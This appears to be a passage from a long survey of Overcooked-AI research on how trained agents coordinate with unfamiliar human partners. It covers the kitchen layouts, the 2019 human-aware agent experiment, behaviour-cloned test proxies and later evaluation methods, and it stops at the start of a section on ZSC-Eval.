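# Overcooked and the study of human-AI coordination in shared tasks

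## The game, the kitchens and the terms needed to read the experiments

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked* that researchers use to study how an artificial agent works with a partner it has never met. Two players, each a person or a program, share a small kitchen and earn points together by delivering soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built Overcooked-AI for the experiment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, where agents trained with a model of human play did better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are over 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked. Almost all of that work varies the partner but uses the same kitchen.

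### The rules, and one soup from start to finish

Ghost Town Games, a two-person studio in Cambridge, released the commercial game *Overcooked* in 2016. Players control chefs who prepare, cook and serve meals against the clock in kitchens full of obstacles.

The research version keeps only onions, dishes and soups, on a grid of square tiles. Players walk on the floor tiles. The remaining tiles hold counters, pots, a serving window, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At every timestep each player picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile the player faces. The player picks up an onion at an onion dispenser, drops it in at a pot, and puts down whatever they are carrying at an empty counter. A soup takes three onions and 20 timesteps of cooking, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. Carroll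 and colleagues ran episodes of 400 timesteps and measured the return, the total reward a team earns in one episode (200 for ten soups).

Both players see the whole kitchen, but neither can see what the other intends to do next. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an agent receives the full map, the items on counters and in pots, both players' positions, the orders and the time at each step.

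Cramped Room, the smallest kitchen, is a good place to trace how one soup is made. The text map below comes from the *Grid & Layouts* documentation for CoGrid, a library for building grid games. C marks a counter, U the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the dishes, @ the serving window, and a blank space the floor.

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

Suppose one cook works alone and starts on the upper left floor tile, facing the onions. The cook picks one up with "interact", moves right to the tile under the pot, turns to face it with "up", and drops the onion in with "interact". Two more trips fill the pot, after 14 actions in total, and the soup starts cooking. It takes 20 timesteps. Meanwhile, the cook fetches a dish in three actions (left, down, interact), returns to the pot in two more, and waits for the remaining 15 timesteps. When the soup is ready, the cook uses "interact" to move it into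 the dish, then delivers it with right, down, interact. The whole job takes about 38 timesteps.

A partner can use that idle time, for instance to set out onions for the next soup, but can also get in the way. The floor has six tiles, and a partner standing on the upper right one blocks the cook's short route to the window. The cook then has to go down, right, down and interact, which takes one extra action.

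Published scores come from slightly different versions of the game. In the 2019 release, a pot starts cooking by itself once it holds three onions. The later release, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI* package, allows soups with up to three ingredients, so a player has to press "interact" once more to start the cooking. Yu and colleagues restored automatic cooking because they thought the extra press changed the experience too much for human players. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used tomatoes instead of onions, gave their agents an image of the kitchen centred on the player, and counted deliveries instead of points. Their tests between agents ran for 540 timesteps, while the people in the study by Zhang and colleagues played for 200 timesteps at a time. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the layout, episode length and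 version all match.

### The five original layouts

A layout is a kitchen map that fixes where the counters, pots, dispensers and serving window are. Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five layouts to make it hard for players either to move without blocking each other or to divide the work between them.

Cramped Room belongs with the first. Either player can do every step, and the two collide easily. Since there is only one pot, a good team keeps it in constant use.

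Coordination Ring is also about movement, but here the map leaves two equally good ways to play:

```
CCCUC
C   U
= C C
O   C
CO@CC
```

The floor is a loop one tile wide around a single counter. Players can reach both pots only from the top right corner, and both onion dispensers only from the bottom left. *MARS-RA* (2026) describes these two corners as choke points. They are four steps apart in either direction, so neither direction is better. But two players who circulate in opposite directions block each other on every lap, which they can avoid by both going the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that, within one population of trained agents, some preferred to go up (clockwise) from the bottom left corner when holding an onion, while others preferred to go right (counterclockwise).

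Asymmetric Advantages puts the players in two closed-off kitchens, with two pots between them that both can reach. On the left, the serving window is close to the pots and the onions are far away. On the right, it is the other way round. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with new partners, points out that either player can make and deliver soup alone. The team earns more if the player on the right mostly fills pots and the player on the left mostly delivers.

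In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room. One player has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving window. Every soup requires passing three onions and a dish across the counter, so neither player can deliver one alone. The players cannot collide, so coordination depends on which item is passed, when, and whether the partner is there to take it.

Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central table, with the onions, dishes, pots and window on four different sides. A player can carry each onion around the table to the pots. Leaving the onion on the table for a partner on the far side to pick up is quicker, but this plan is not obvious, and the effort is wasted if the partner ignores the onion.

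Forced Coordination is the only one of the five kitchens that requires cooperation. In the other four, a single strong player can make whole soups alone, so a high team score could reflect one partner's skill as much as teamwork. Later researchers have added more kitchens, including some with tomatoes and some with hidden recipes.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more in a shared task

Agents trained by playing against other agents, often past versions of themselves, have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft. They had never played a human in training, but this did little to hurt their performance against one. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right, and then the human moves left or right.

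The first tree is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The AI assumes the human will play well, so it goes right, where the human's best reply is to go left and leave the AI with 3 points. If the human goes right by mistake, the AI gets 7.

The second tree is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same reward. The AI assumes the human will play well, so it goes left, expecting the human to choose the branch worth 8 to both of them. If the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

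The AI's chosen move therefore earns at least 3 in the first game, which is competitive, and at most 8 in the second, which is cooperative. If the human slips with probability p, the move is worth 3 + 4p on average in the first game and 8 − 7p in the second. The competitive agent can ignore p, since any error only adds to its score. The cooperative agent has to estimate how its partner really plays, because its other move may well be better if p is large enough.

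Carroll and colleagues give a kitchen version of the same failure, set in Asymmetric Advantages. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the human to turn around and add the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the human is clearly on the way to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes a perfect partner still heads for its own dishes, so both players go for the same soup and neither fills the pot.

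The guaranteed minimum in the zero-sum game holds only for a player that has solved the game. A trained network approximates that solution and can still blunder in a position it has never seen. The game trees also don't show how large the loss will be in practice. Human-AI teams had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, though Carroll and colleagues suspected that much of this was due to the AI's individual skill. Experiments are needed to measure how much a mistaken assumption about the partner hurts a team's performance in a kitchen.

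### Notation and terms

Formally, the kitchen is a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states (everything on the map at one moment), a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a reward R that both players share. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each of the six in any given state. If the agent follows policy π and the partner follows policy σ, their expected return is

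J(π, σ) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at timestep t, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions, and E is the average over everything random in the two policies and the game. In words, J(agent, partner) is the score that this pair can expect in one episode. In training, researchers usually count later rewards for slightly less. Carroll and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a factor of 0.99 per timestep.

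Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high J by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. Most of the Overcooked work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy so that a few lucky episodes do not ruin it. Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random and rarely makes a delivery, so Carroll and colleagues gave small extra rewards for useful steps, such as placing an onion in a pot, and reduced them to zero as training went on.

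In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so training raises J(π, π). This tends to produce an agent that plays well with its copy but with few other partners, because it can settle on any convention that works with itself. A convention is one of several workable ways to divide or time the work, such as going clockwise in Coordination Ring, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. Strouse and colleagues give the everyday example of two people walking towards each other, who can pass on either side as long as they choose compatibly. Carroll and colleagues mention a much stranger convention, in which agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. No human would immediately have understood this.

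Cross-play exposes such habits. Researchers train several agents separately, usually by the same method with different random starting points, and then pair them with one another. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) calls the self-play return minus the cross-play return the SP-XP gap. The test needs no human participants. Agents that do badly with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to do well with unfamiliar ones. A good result is weaker evidence, because every run may have settled on the same convention, and people may not share it.

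Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training, without any practice together. Gessler and colleagues apply the term more strictly to training methods. In their sense, a method achieves zero-shot coordination if agents trained separately with it can cooperate the first time they meet. Strouse and colleagues use the term more loosely for play with any new partner, human or artificial, as do most studies with human participants.

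A best response to a partner σ is the policy π that earns the highest return, J(π, σ), with that partner. A best response to a set of partners is the π with the highest average return over the set. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which partners belong in that set.

One candidate is a model that imitates a person. Behaviour cloning trains it on recorded games by ordinary supervised learning. The network takes a state as input and assigns a probability to each of the six actions, and the penalty is larger when it gave a lower probability to the person's actual move. Behaviour cloning does not use the reward, so a clone copies slow or clumsy play along with the good. Researchers use one clone, the human model, as the agent's partner during training, and another, the human proxy, in place of a person at test time. The proxy is cloned from separate data. An agent trained by reinforcement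 learning with a human model as its partner is a human-aware agent, which papers label PPO_BC or BCP.

Other candidates come from changing what the partner wants. An event-based reward is a weighted sum of things that happen in the game:

reward = w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (dishes placed on a counter) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

A weight of 20 on deliveries and zero on everything else gives the original scoring rule for onion soup. Other weights describe a cook with personal preferences, such as liking to handle tomatoes or avoiding carrying dishes. Yu and colleagues count events such as picking up an onion or spoiling a pot with the wrong ingredient, and vary the weights at random to produce training partners that are not simply trying to maximise the score.

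## The 2019 experiment: training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues predicted that agents trained only with other agents would score much lower with people than with their own copies, and that including a model of human play in training would recover a good part of the loss. They tested both predictions in simulation, with a partner trained to imitate human players, and then with 60 people.

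### How the human-aware agent is made

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing each of the five layouts. They recruited the players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept between 12 and 17 games per layout. They randomly split each layout's games in half and used behavior cloning to train a player from each half. One clone, labelled BC, served as the human model in training, and the other as the human proxy.

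The next step makes the training clone part of the environment. If the partner is a fixed program, the agent can treat the partner's moves like the cooking time of a soup, as one more thing that happens in the kitchen. The rule for the next state becomes

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b BC(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where s, a and b are the state and the two players' actions as before, s′ is the next state, BC(b | s) the probability that the clone picks b, and T the game's original rule. The sum runs over the partner's six possible actions. Nobody has to compute it in training: the clone picks a move at each timestep, the kitchen changes accordingly, and the agent learns from the score. What remains is a single-player game. PPO searches for the policy π with the highest J(π, BC), which is a best response to the clone.

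Training with the clone from the first episode failed on most layouts. The clone can already make soup and the reward is shared, so an untrained agent gets a decent return by doing almost nothing. These agents tended to let the clone work alone and never learned to cook well.

Carroll and colleagues therefore began with pure self-play, where an agent that can't cook has a partner that can't cook either. They then reduced the share of self-play in a straight line to zero and finished the training with the clone alone. If λ is the share of self-play, the agent was in effect maximising

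λ · J(π, π) + (1 − λ) · J(π, BC).

In Cramped Room, λ stayed at 1 for the first 500,000 timesteps and then fell to 0 by 3 million, so the agent was playing half its games with the clone at 1.75 million. In Asymmetric Advantages, λ fell more slowly, between 1 million and 7 million timesteps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play because the clone cannot deliver a soup in that layout without the agent's help.

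### The agents it had to beat

The plainest rival is an agent trained by PPO in self-play alone.

Population-based training (PBT) adds some variety in partners. Carroll and colleagues trained three agents at a time, in every possible pairing. After each round, a copy of the best agent replaced the worst one, with some of its training settings changed at random. Three agents that train together throughout can still settle on a single shared convention, and copying the best one makes them more alike. This may limit how much training with several partners helps an agent cope with a new one.

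The third comparison agent, the coupled planner, does not learn. It finds the best joint plan for both players, carries out only the first action, observes what the partner did, and plans again. To make this feasible, the researchers computed the players' joint routes between all locations in advance. The planner then uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to combine larger steps such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish", looking three deliveries ahead. It excludes leaving things on counters, which matters little on the two layouts where they used it.

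Carroll and colleagues also tested the clone itself as the agent. A reviewer of their NeurIPS submission thought this was an inappropriate baseline because the task is to work with a person, not to act like one. It is still a useful control, because if the clone had scored as well as the human-aware agent, reinforcement learning would have added nothing to plain imitation.

Finally, a "gold standard" agent was trained with the human proxy itself, the partner it would meet in the test. Its score estimates how well any agent could do with that partner. When a self-play agent scores lower with the proxy than with its copy, part of the drop is because the proxy is a weaker player. The gold standard has the same weak partner, so the gap between its score and the self-play agent's is the part of the drop that better training could recover. The gap between the gold standard and the human-aware agent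 is the loss from training with a somewhat different clone.

### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues averaged each agent's return over 100 games and trained every learning agent five times with different random seeds. They also swapped the two players' starting positions, which mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two sides have different jobs.

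The self-play and PBT agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the proxy, their scores dropped a lot, and they struggled to match the plain clone, which fell far short of the gold standard. The human-aware agent outscored the self-play and PBT agents and came closer to the gold standard. The gold standard agent played with the same proxy, so the proxy's clumsiness cannot fully explain the self-play agents' drop in score.

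The oddest result came from Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agent, in one of the two starting positions, earned more with the proxy than with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that the proxy's role is hard to learn by reinforcement learning. When the human-aware agent had to fill that role, its training did not work very well, and it left most of the hard work to its partner. A low score on this layout can therefore come from poor cooking as well as poor coordination.

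The quality of the clones also varied by layout. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much lower, so the human-aware agent trained with a poor imitation of a person there.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, later retested the PBT and human-aware agents on all five layouts. They paired each agent with a copy of itself, then with the other agent. The figures show the average number of soups delivered.

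| Layout | PBT agent with a copy | Human-aware agent with a copy | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 4.93 | 4.83 | 3.75 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4.33 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.04 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
| Forced Coordination | 4.30 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 3.99 | 2.20 | 1.17 |

The mixed team scored below both matched teams on every layout. If the only problem were that one agent cooks worse than the other, it should have scored between them. Compared with the weaker matched team, the mixed team lost about 13% in Asymmetric Advantages and 47% in Counter Circuit, where the quickest plan depends on a partner picking up onions from the central table. The results also show a limit of the 2019 method, because training with a model cloned from human play produced an agent that suited that model but still coordinated badly with a different kind of partner.

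### Why planning with the wrong human model gets stuck

With the planners, Carroll and colleagues could check whether the pattern was specific to neural networks. Planning took so much computation that they ran it on only two layouts, in runs of 100 timesteps instead of 400, and multiplied the scores by four.

Two copies of the coupled planner scored higher than any pair of self-play agents. When the planner was paired with the human proxy, its score fell far below the gold standard. Much of the drop seemed to occur because the planner assumes that its partner moves as efficiently as possible, while the proxy, like the people it imitates, is much slower. A planner that works around its partner's predicted moves did far better when the researchers gave it the proxy's policy to predict from.

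The same planner failed when it had the training clone as its model and the proxy as its partner. To predict a partner that chooses at random, the planner would have to consider several possible actions at every timestep, and the number of possible futures would soon become unmanageable. So the researchers made every player in these tests deterministic, with the clone and the proxy always taking their most probable action in each state.

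Suppose the planner and the proxy meet face to face in a narrow passage. The clone predicts that a person in the proxy's position would step back, so the planner walks forward. But the proxy's most probable action is also to walk forward, so they collide and neither moves. Because the state hasn't changed, both make the same choice at the next timestep, and this can continue until the end of the game. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because each new plan starts from the same state and the same wrong prediction. In the other simulations, the players picked their actions partly at random, which lets a pair eventually break out of such a loop.

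The planner result is therefore less favourable to cloning than the PPO result. It shows that an accurate model of the partner helps a great deal, but that a partly wrong one can be useless to an agent that relies on it completely. It is unknown how much of the failure would remain if the planner allowed for randomness.

### The study with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts in a fixed order with only one kind of agent as a partner (self-play, PBT or human-aware).

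The human-aware agent did best on three layouts and roughly matched the better of the two other agents on the remaining two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, teams of the agent and a person outscored pairs of people. The scores for pairs of people come from the first 400 timesteps of longer games, so those players had no reason to hurry to deliver a last soup by timestep 400, though the researchers expected this to matter little.

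An analysis of variance, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, showed that the kind of agent affected the return (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, returns were significantly higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the PBT agent (p < .01).

The human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent depends partly on which games are counted. Before this analysis the researchers removed 41 games: 15 with the PBT agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew that their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspected that these people were trying to find its weaknesses. With all games included, the human-aware agent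 was still significantly ahead of the PBT agent, but its lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). The overall effect was also weaker, at F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper gives p < .01 for this too, but this result corresponds to a p of about .018.

Both analyses have more than 200 degrees of freedom, but only 60 people took part, so the analyses must have counted games rather than people. Each person played up to five games, and someone who plays well on one layout will probably play well on the next, so the real uncertainty is likely larger than the p-values suggest.

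One of Carroll and colleagues' reviewers also noted that the agents' error bars overlapped on all but two layouts. Another asked about practice effects, since people seemed to play the layouts in the same order every time. A fixed order gives no agent an advantage, but it makes the layouts hard to compare because people had more experience when they reached the later ones. The study is decent evidence that the human-aware agent was better on average, but weaker evidence about individual layouts.

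### Why the advantage shrank with real partners

The human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues' main guess is that people adapt during a game. A person can learn the agent's habits and adjust to them, while the proxy plays the same way throughout. Adapting helps most with the self-play and PBT agents, which have the most peculiar habits, and less with the human-aware agent, which already fits ordinary human play fairly well.

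The training clone also probably resembles the proxy more closely than it resembles a new person playing with an AI, because the clone and the proxy came from the same pool of games and the same cloning method. Carroll and colleagues thought that wrong expectations about its partner had held back the human-aware agent on some layouts, including the two with poor clones, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

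Even so, both clones predicted people's moves much better than the self-play and PBT agents did. The researchers tested this by using each agent to predict the person's moves in the recorded human-AI games, assuming that the person would act as the agent does. The self-play and PBT agents were poor predictors, and often gave almost no probability to the action the person took.

The researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran the simulations, but not the study. People therefore played with slightly older versions of the agents, which may explain some of the difference between the simulation and user study results.

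### What the agents did in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see what affected the scores. They present their observations as speculation and do not report how often each behaviour occurred.

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent waited for that person to deliver a soup from the top one. Training did not discourage this habit because the agent's partner was a copy of itself that also used only the top pot. The human-aware agent had trained with a model of human play that used both pots, and it learned to use either, depending on the situation.

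In Coordination Ring, the looped layout led to collisions between agents and people. The self-play and PBT agents usually went round in one fixed direction for any given part of the job, while people had no such preference. When an agent and a person met head on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way.

The human-aware agent was more flexible. It stuck to the shorter route when carrying a dish to a finished soup, even with a person standing in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever route suited the person's choice. Carroll and colleagues describe this as taking on both leader and follower roles.

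In Cramped Room, people adapted to the agents. After picking up a soup, the self-play and PBT agents always moved right, moved down and then chose "interact" to deliver it, even when a person stood in the upper right corner, blocking the way. People learned to keep out of that corner. When people adapt like this, the team's score recovers, but the score alone doesn't show that they did all the adjusting.

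The human-aware agent cannot use this ability. Its training partner never learned during a game, so the agent was not rewarded for behaving in ways that a person could easily pick up. Carroll and colleagues suggested several remedies, such as human models with a memory, and agents that choose during play whichever of several human models best fits their current partner.

### Human play, or just more variety?

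Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for these results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent. It wanders, hesitates and leaves things in odd places, so an agent that trains with it has to deal with a wider range of situations. Perhaps the benefit comes from this variety and not from the clone's resemblance to a person. If so, an equally erratic partner built without human data would work just as well, and researchers would not need to collect recorded games.

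They thought this unlikely for two reasons. PBT is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does, yet the PBT agents had the same trouble with human partners. Planners also showed the same broad pattern, even though a planner computes what to do from whatever state it is in, so no state is unfamiliar to it.

The argument from PBT is weak because the population had only three agents, all trained together. Their failure shows that so little variety was not enough, but it doesn't show what effect a wider range of partners would have.

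The planner is better evidence that wrong assumptions about a partner can lower scores on their own, because its loss with the proxy must come from such assumptions. But that does not show that the neural networks failed for the same reason. Wrong assumptions and unfamiliar states could both have contributed to their failure, in unknown proportions. The planner's results also do not show that a clone helps, since the planner got stuck in loops when it had to rely on one.

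The gold standard's results do not separate the two explanations either. An agent trained with the proxy has the right expectations about its partner and has also practised in exactly the states that partner leads to. The human-aware agent has weaker forms of both advantages.

A direct test would require training another agent with a partner as erratic as the clone but not modelled on people. If the human-aware agent still performed better, the human data would explain its advantage. One reviewer mentions that Carroll and colleagues' reply to the reviews included a comparison with "noisy optimality", an older way of modelling people as good players who make random errors. This sounds close to the missing control, but the published paper does not include it.

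The 2019 agents struggled with unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues tried the released versions by hand and found that all three kinds, including the human-aware one, could stall even in Cramped Room once a person had left plates on several counters. So training with a clone had not prepared the human-aware agent for everything an ordinary person might do.

Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance without human data. In a follow-up, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, started training games from states that people had reached, which made agents better at handling unusual situations but did not raise their average return with held-out partners. The 2019 team also suggested training a single agent to play on arbitrary layouts. Across many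 kitchens, self-play agents might no longer be able to rely on habits such as using only the top pot, and might have to learn the more general ways of coordinating that people use. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a later experiment of this kind, with computer-generated kitchens.

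## Cloned human players as test partners

Researchers kept using cloned players as test partners after the 2019 experiment. *ZSC-Eval* lists nine Overcooked papers that tested agents with clones, including the original. A clone costs almost nothing to run, and every research group can test with the same one. But its scores stand in for scores with people, so they are useful only if an agent that does better with the clone also does better with a person.

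### Building a proxy from a dozen games

Carroll and colleagues began with recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of a test game. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example, and 280 in Asymmetric Advantages). Nobody can deliver a soup alone in Forced Coordination, so the cut-off of 160 there must rest on some other estimate. This left 16 games each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 17 for Asymmetric Advantages, 15 for Counter Circuit and 12 for Forced Coordination. The filter removes people who weren't trying, but probably also some beginners and badly matched pairs, whom an agent would meet in practice.

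The researchers split each layout's games between the training clone and the proxy, then separated every game into two records, one for each player. In Forced Coordination, an even split gives the proxy six games, so it imitates at most twelve people. The researchers trained each model on 85% of its half of the data and used the other 15% to check its predictions.

A network that sees the whole map could easily memorise so few games, so Carroll and colleagues described each state with 64 hand-designed numbers. Most give the positions, relative to each player, of the other player and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser of each kind, serving window, and pot in each of five conditions (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready). The rest give the direction a player faces, whether an empty counter is next to the player, and the player's position on the map. The numbers leave out how many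 dishes are on the counters and everything that happened earlier in the game. The agents trained by reinforcement learning received the full map as a stack of 20 grids.

The clone is a small network with two layers of 64 units and about 8,700 adjustable weights. The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, generative adversarial imitation learning, but plain cloning did better in preliminary tests.

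The clones sometimes got stuck, such as by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers hand-coded a rule that makes a clone take a random action after it has been stuck in the same position for three or more timesteps. As far as they could tell, this had no significant side effects. But a person may also stand still to wait for a soup or to think. When Knott and colleagues fitted a hand-written player to human games on other layouts, the best fit paused on about 60% of timesteps. If each pause were independent of the last, it would stand still throughout about 22% of three-timestep stretches (0.6³).

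Carroll and colleagues trained five clones on each half of the data and picked one from each by hand. They chose the pair so that the proxy, which stands in for a person in the test, scored slightly higher than the training clone when each played with a copy of itself. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates, so the training clone should also play a little worse than the proxy. This is sensible, but it means that all the 2019 simulation scores on a given layout depend on one hand-picked partner. The error bars cover only the variation from retraining the agent, so they don't show how much the scores would change with another proxy.

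### Where a clone differs from a person

The clones play poorly on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so they are weak test partners on those layouts. A partner that rarely does its share of the work lowers every agent's score, which makes good and bad agents harder to tell apart.

The proxy also can't adapt, so its scores probably understate how well agents with odd habits would do with a person, who would soon learn to work around those habits. Knott and colleagues point out that cloning produces human-like play only in situations similar to those in the data. All the recorded games were between people, so an agent with unusual habits can lead the proxy into states that no recorded pair reached. Each strange move by the proxy then takes the game further from the data, so its play may be least human-like with the most unusual agents.

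Yu and colleagues checked how much of the range of human play the clones reproduce. For each game, they calculated a player's share of the team's deliveries and of the ingredients placed in pots. They plotted these shares for recorded human games and for the clones' games on three layouts (Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit). The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the area that the human games did.

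Cloning itself causes some of this narrowness. Suppose half the players on a layout always deliver and never fill pots, while the other half do the reverse. The clone has no memory of which kind of player it is imitating, so it switches between the two jobs at random and splits its work about evenly between them, which no one in the data did. However, Yu and colleagues' plot uses only two statistics and can't show whether the missing variety would change which agent performs best.

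More data would help with some of these faults. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) built proxies for the card game Hanabi from a far larger collection of human games. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little data, but that is still about 40 times the 76 games used to build all the 2019 Overcooked clones. They kept the proxies on their own system, so other researchers can't train agents with the proxies used to test them.

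### The same proxies, very different scores

Scores can differ widely between papers even when the test partners are identical. Yu and colleagues used the proxies released with the 2019 code and retrained several existing methods. Three of these train an agent with a pool of varied self-play partners: Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) and Trajectory Diversity (TrajDiv). The fourth method, their own Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), adds partners that follow hidden preferences. The table compares the average returns with the best previously published scores.

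| Layout and agent's starting position | Best published | FCP, retrained | MEP, retrained | TrajDiv, retrained | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, 1 | 141.1 | 282.8 | 291.7 | 289.3 | 300.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, 2 | 84.6 | 203.8 | 203.4 | 194.2 | 217.1 |
| Coordination Ring, 1 | 92.7 | 161.3 | 161.8 | 150.8 | 160.0 |
| Coordination Ring, 2 | 107.3 | 161.0 | 164.2 | 142.1 | 160.6 |
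| Counter Circuit, 1 | 54.5 | 95.9 | 108.8 | 60.1 | 107.4 |
| Counter Circuit, 2 | 55.8 | 92.7 | 111.1 | 53.7 | 106.6 |

In Coordination Ring, the best published score from the first position was 92.7, but two older methods reached about 161 when retrained, a gain of nearly 70 points from better training alone. The new method, HSP, scored within two points of both. If Yu and colleagues had compared HSP only with the published scores, it would have looked like a very large advance.

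Several changes probably contributed. For MEP, Yu and colleagues gave the agent a network with memory, enlarged the pool of training partners from 15 to 36, and updated the agent on games with many partners at once, where the released code used one. They also ran 300 games in parallel, because they found that HSP's training became unstable with 50 or 100 and broke down on three layouts. They didn't measure each change's effect, but they tested two choices separately. Doubling the pool again to 72 partners made little difference. Choosing partners uniformly, instead of favouring the ones MEP did badly with, raised its score in Counter Circuit from 94.4 to 108.8 when it played in the first position. This setting affects the score there more than the choice between MEP and HSP does.

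A proxy score depends on both the method and how well the research group trained its agents. Methods can be compared fairly only when the same group trains all the agents, using the same code and a similar amount of practice.

### Unit tests for unusual situations

Knott and colleagues looked for a test that doesn't depend on average return, because an agent can score well on average and still fail completely in a situation that comes up once in a hundred games. In preliminary trials, human play varied so much that getting a clear result from tests with people would have required a huge number of participants. They also couldn't simply search for the worst possible partner, because that partner would stand at the serving window and block every delivery.

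They borrowed the idea of unit testing from software engineering, where programmers write small checks for cases that might break a program. Each Overcooked test sets up a situation in which the right behaviour is obvious to a person, then records whether the agent does it within a time limit. The suite has ten kinds of situation in three groups:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is on a counter, for example, or the agent is holding the wrong object, or there are far more objects on the counters than usual. The right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is.
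- **Difficult partners.** The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs, or wants to get past, or is holding the same object and is closer to where it is needed.
- **Partners that take time to recognise.** The partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's jobs.

Each situation has several versions with slightly different positions, since a trained network may pass one and fail another. The researchers ran 50 trials and used the share of successes as the score. They dropped situations where a sensible player could do more than one thing.

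To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran them on a hand-written planner set to its most capable level. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with difficult partners and 75% of those that were supposed to need memory. The planner has almost no memory, yet it did better on the memory tests than trained agents whose networks had one, so these tests may mostly measure general competence.

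Knott and colleagues then trained agents on four new layouts with one human clone, a group of 20 clones, hand-written players with adjustable human-like habits, or a mixture. They compared the agents' test results with their average return alongside 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half hand-written. No agent scored above 65% on the tests.

Test scores and return often gave conflicting results. Starting training games from states that people had reached raised the test scores, but it did not change the return when the training partners were clones and lowered it when they were hand-written. Training with a mixture of both kinds raised the return without improving the test scores much. The researchers attribute the higher return to the held-out partners being the same kind of mixture, so the agent had already trained with similar partners. The gain also came entirely from one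 layout, Bottleneck, where players have to take turns in a narrow passage. Training with 20 clones gave better results than training with one on both measures.

The researchers also ran the tests on the clones. Averaged over the layouts, the best clones passed 21% of the tests with unusual states, 45% of those with difficult partners and 29% of those involving memory. Hand-written players fitted to the same human games passed 81%, 74% and 53%. These clones were trained on 28 to 31 games per layout, about twice as many as in 2019. The tests measure how sensibly a player acts rather than how closely it resembles a person, and people make mistakes too. But most people would pick up a finished soup from a counter, and a test partner that fails four out of five tests of this kind is a poor substitute for a person in unusual states.

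The suite lacks any evidence that agents with higher test scores do better with people. Its designers decided what counts as correct, and they say that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

### ZSC-Eval: test partners with preferences

*ZSC-Eval* replaces the single clone with a varied set of artificial partners and doesn't need human data. The toolkit generates candidate partners, selects a subset, and measures how close the agent comes to the best possible result with each one.

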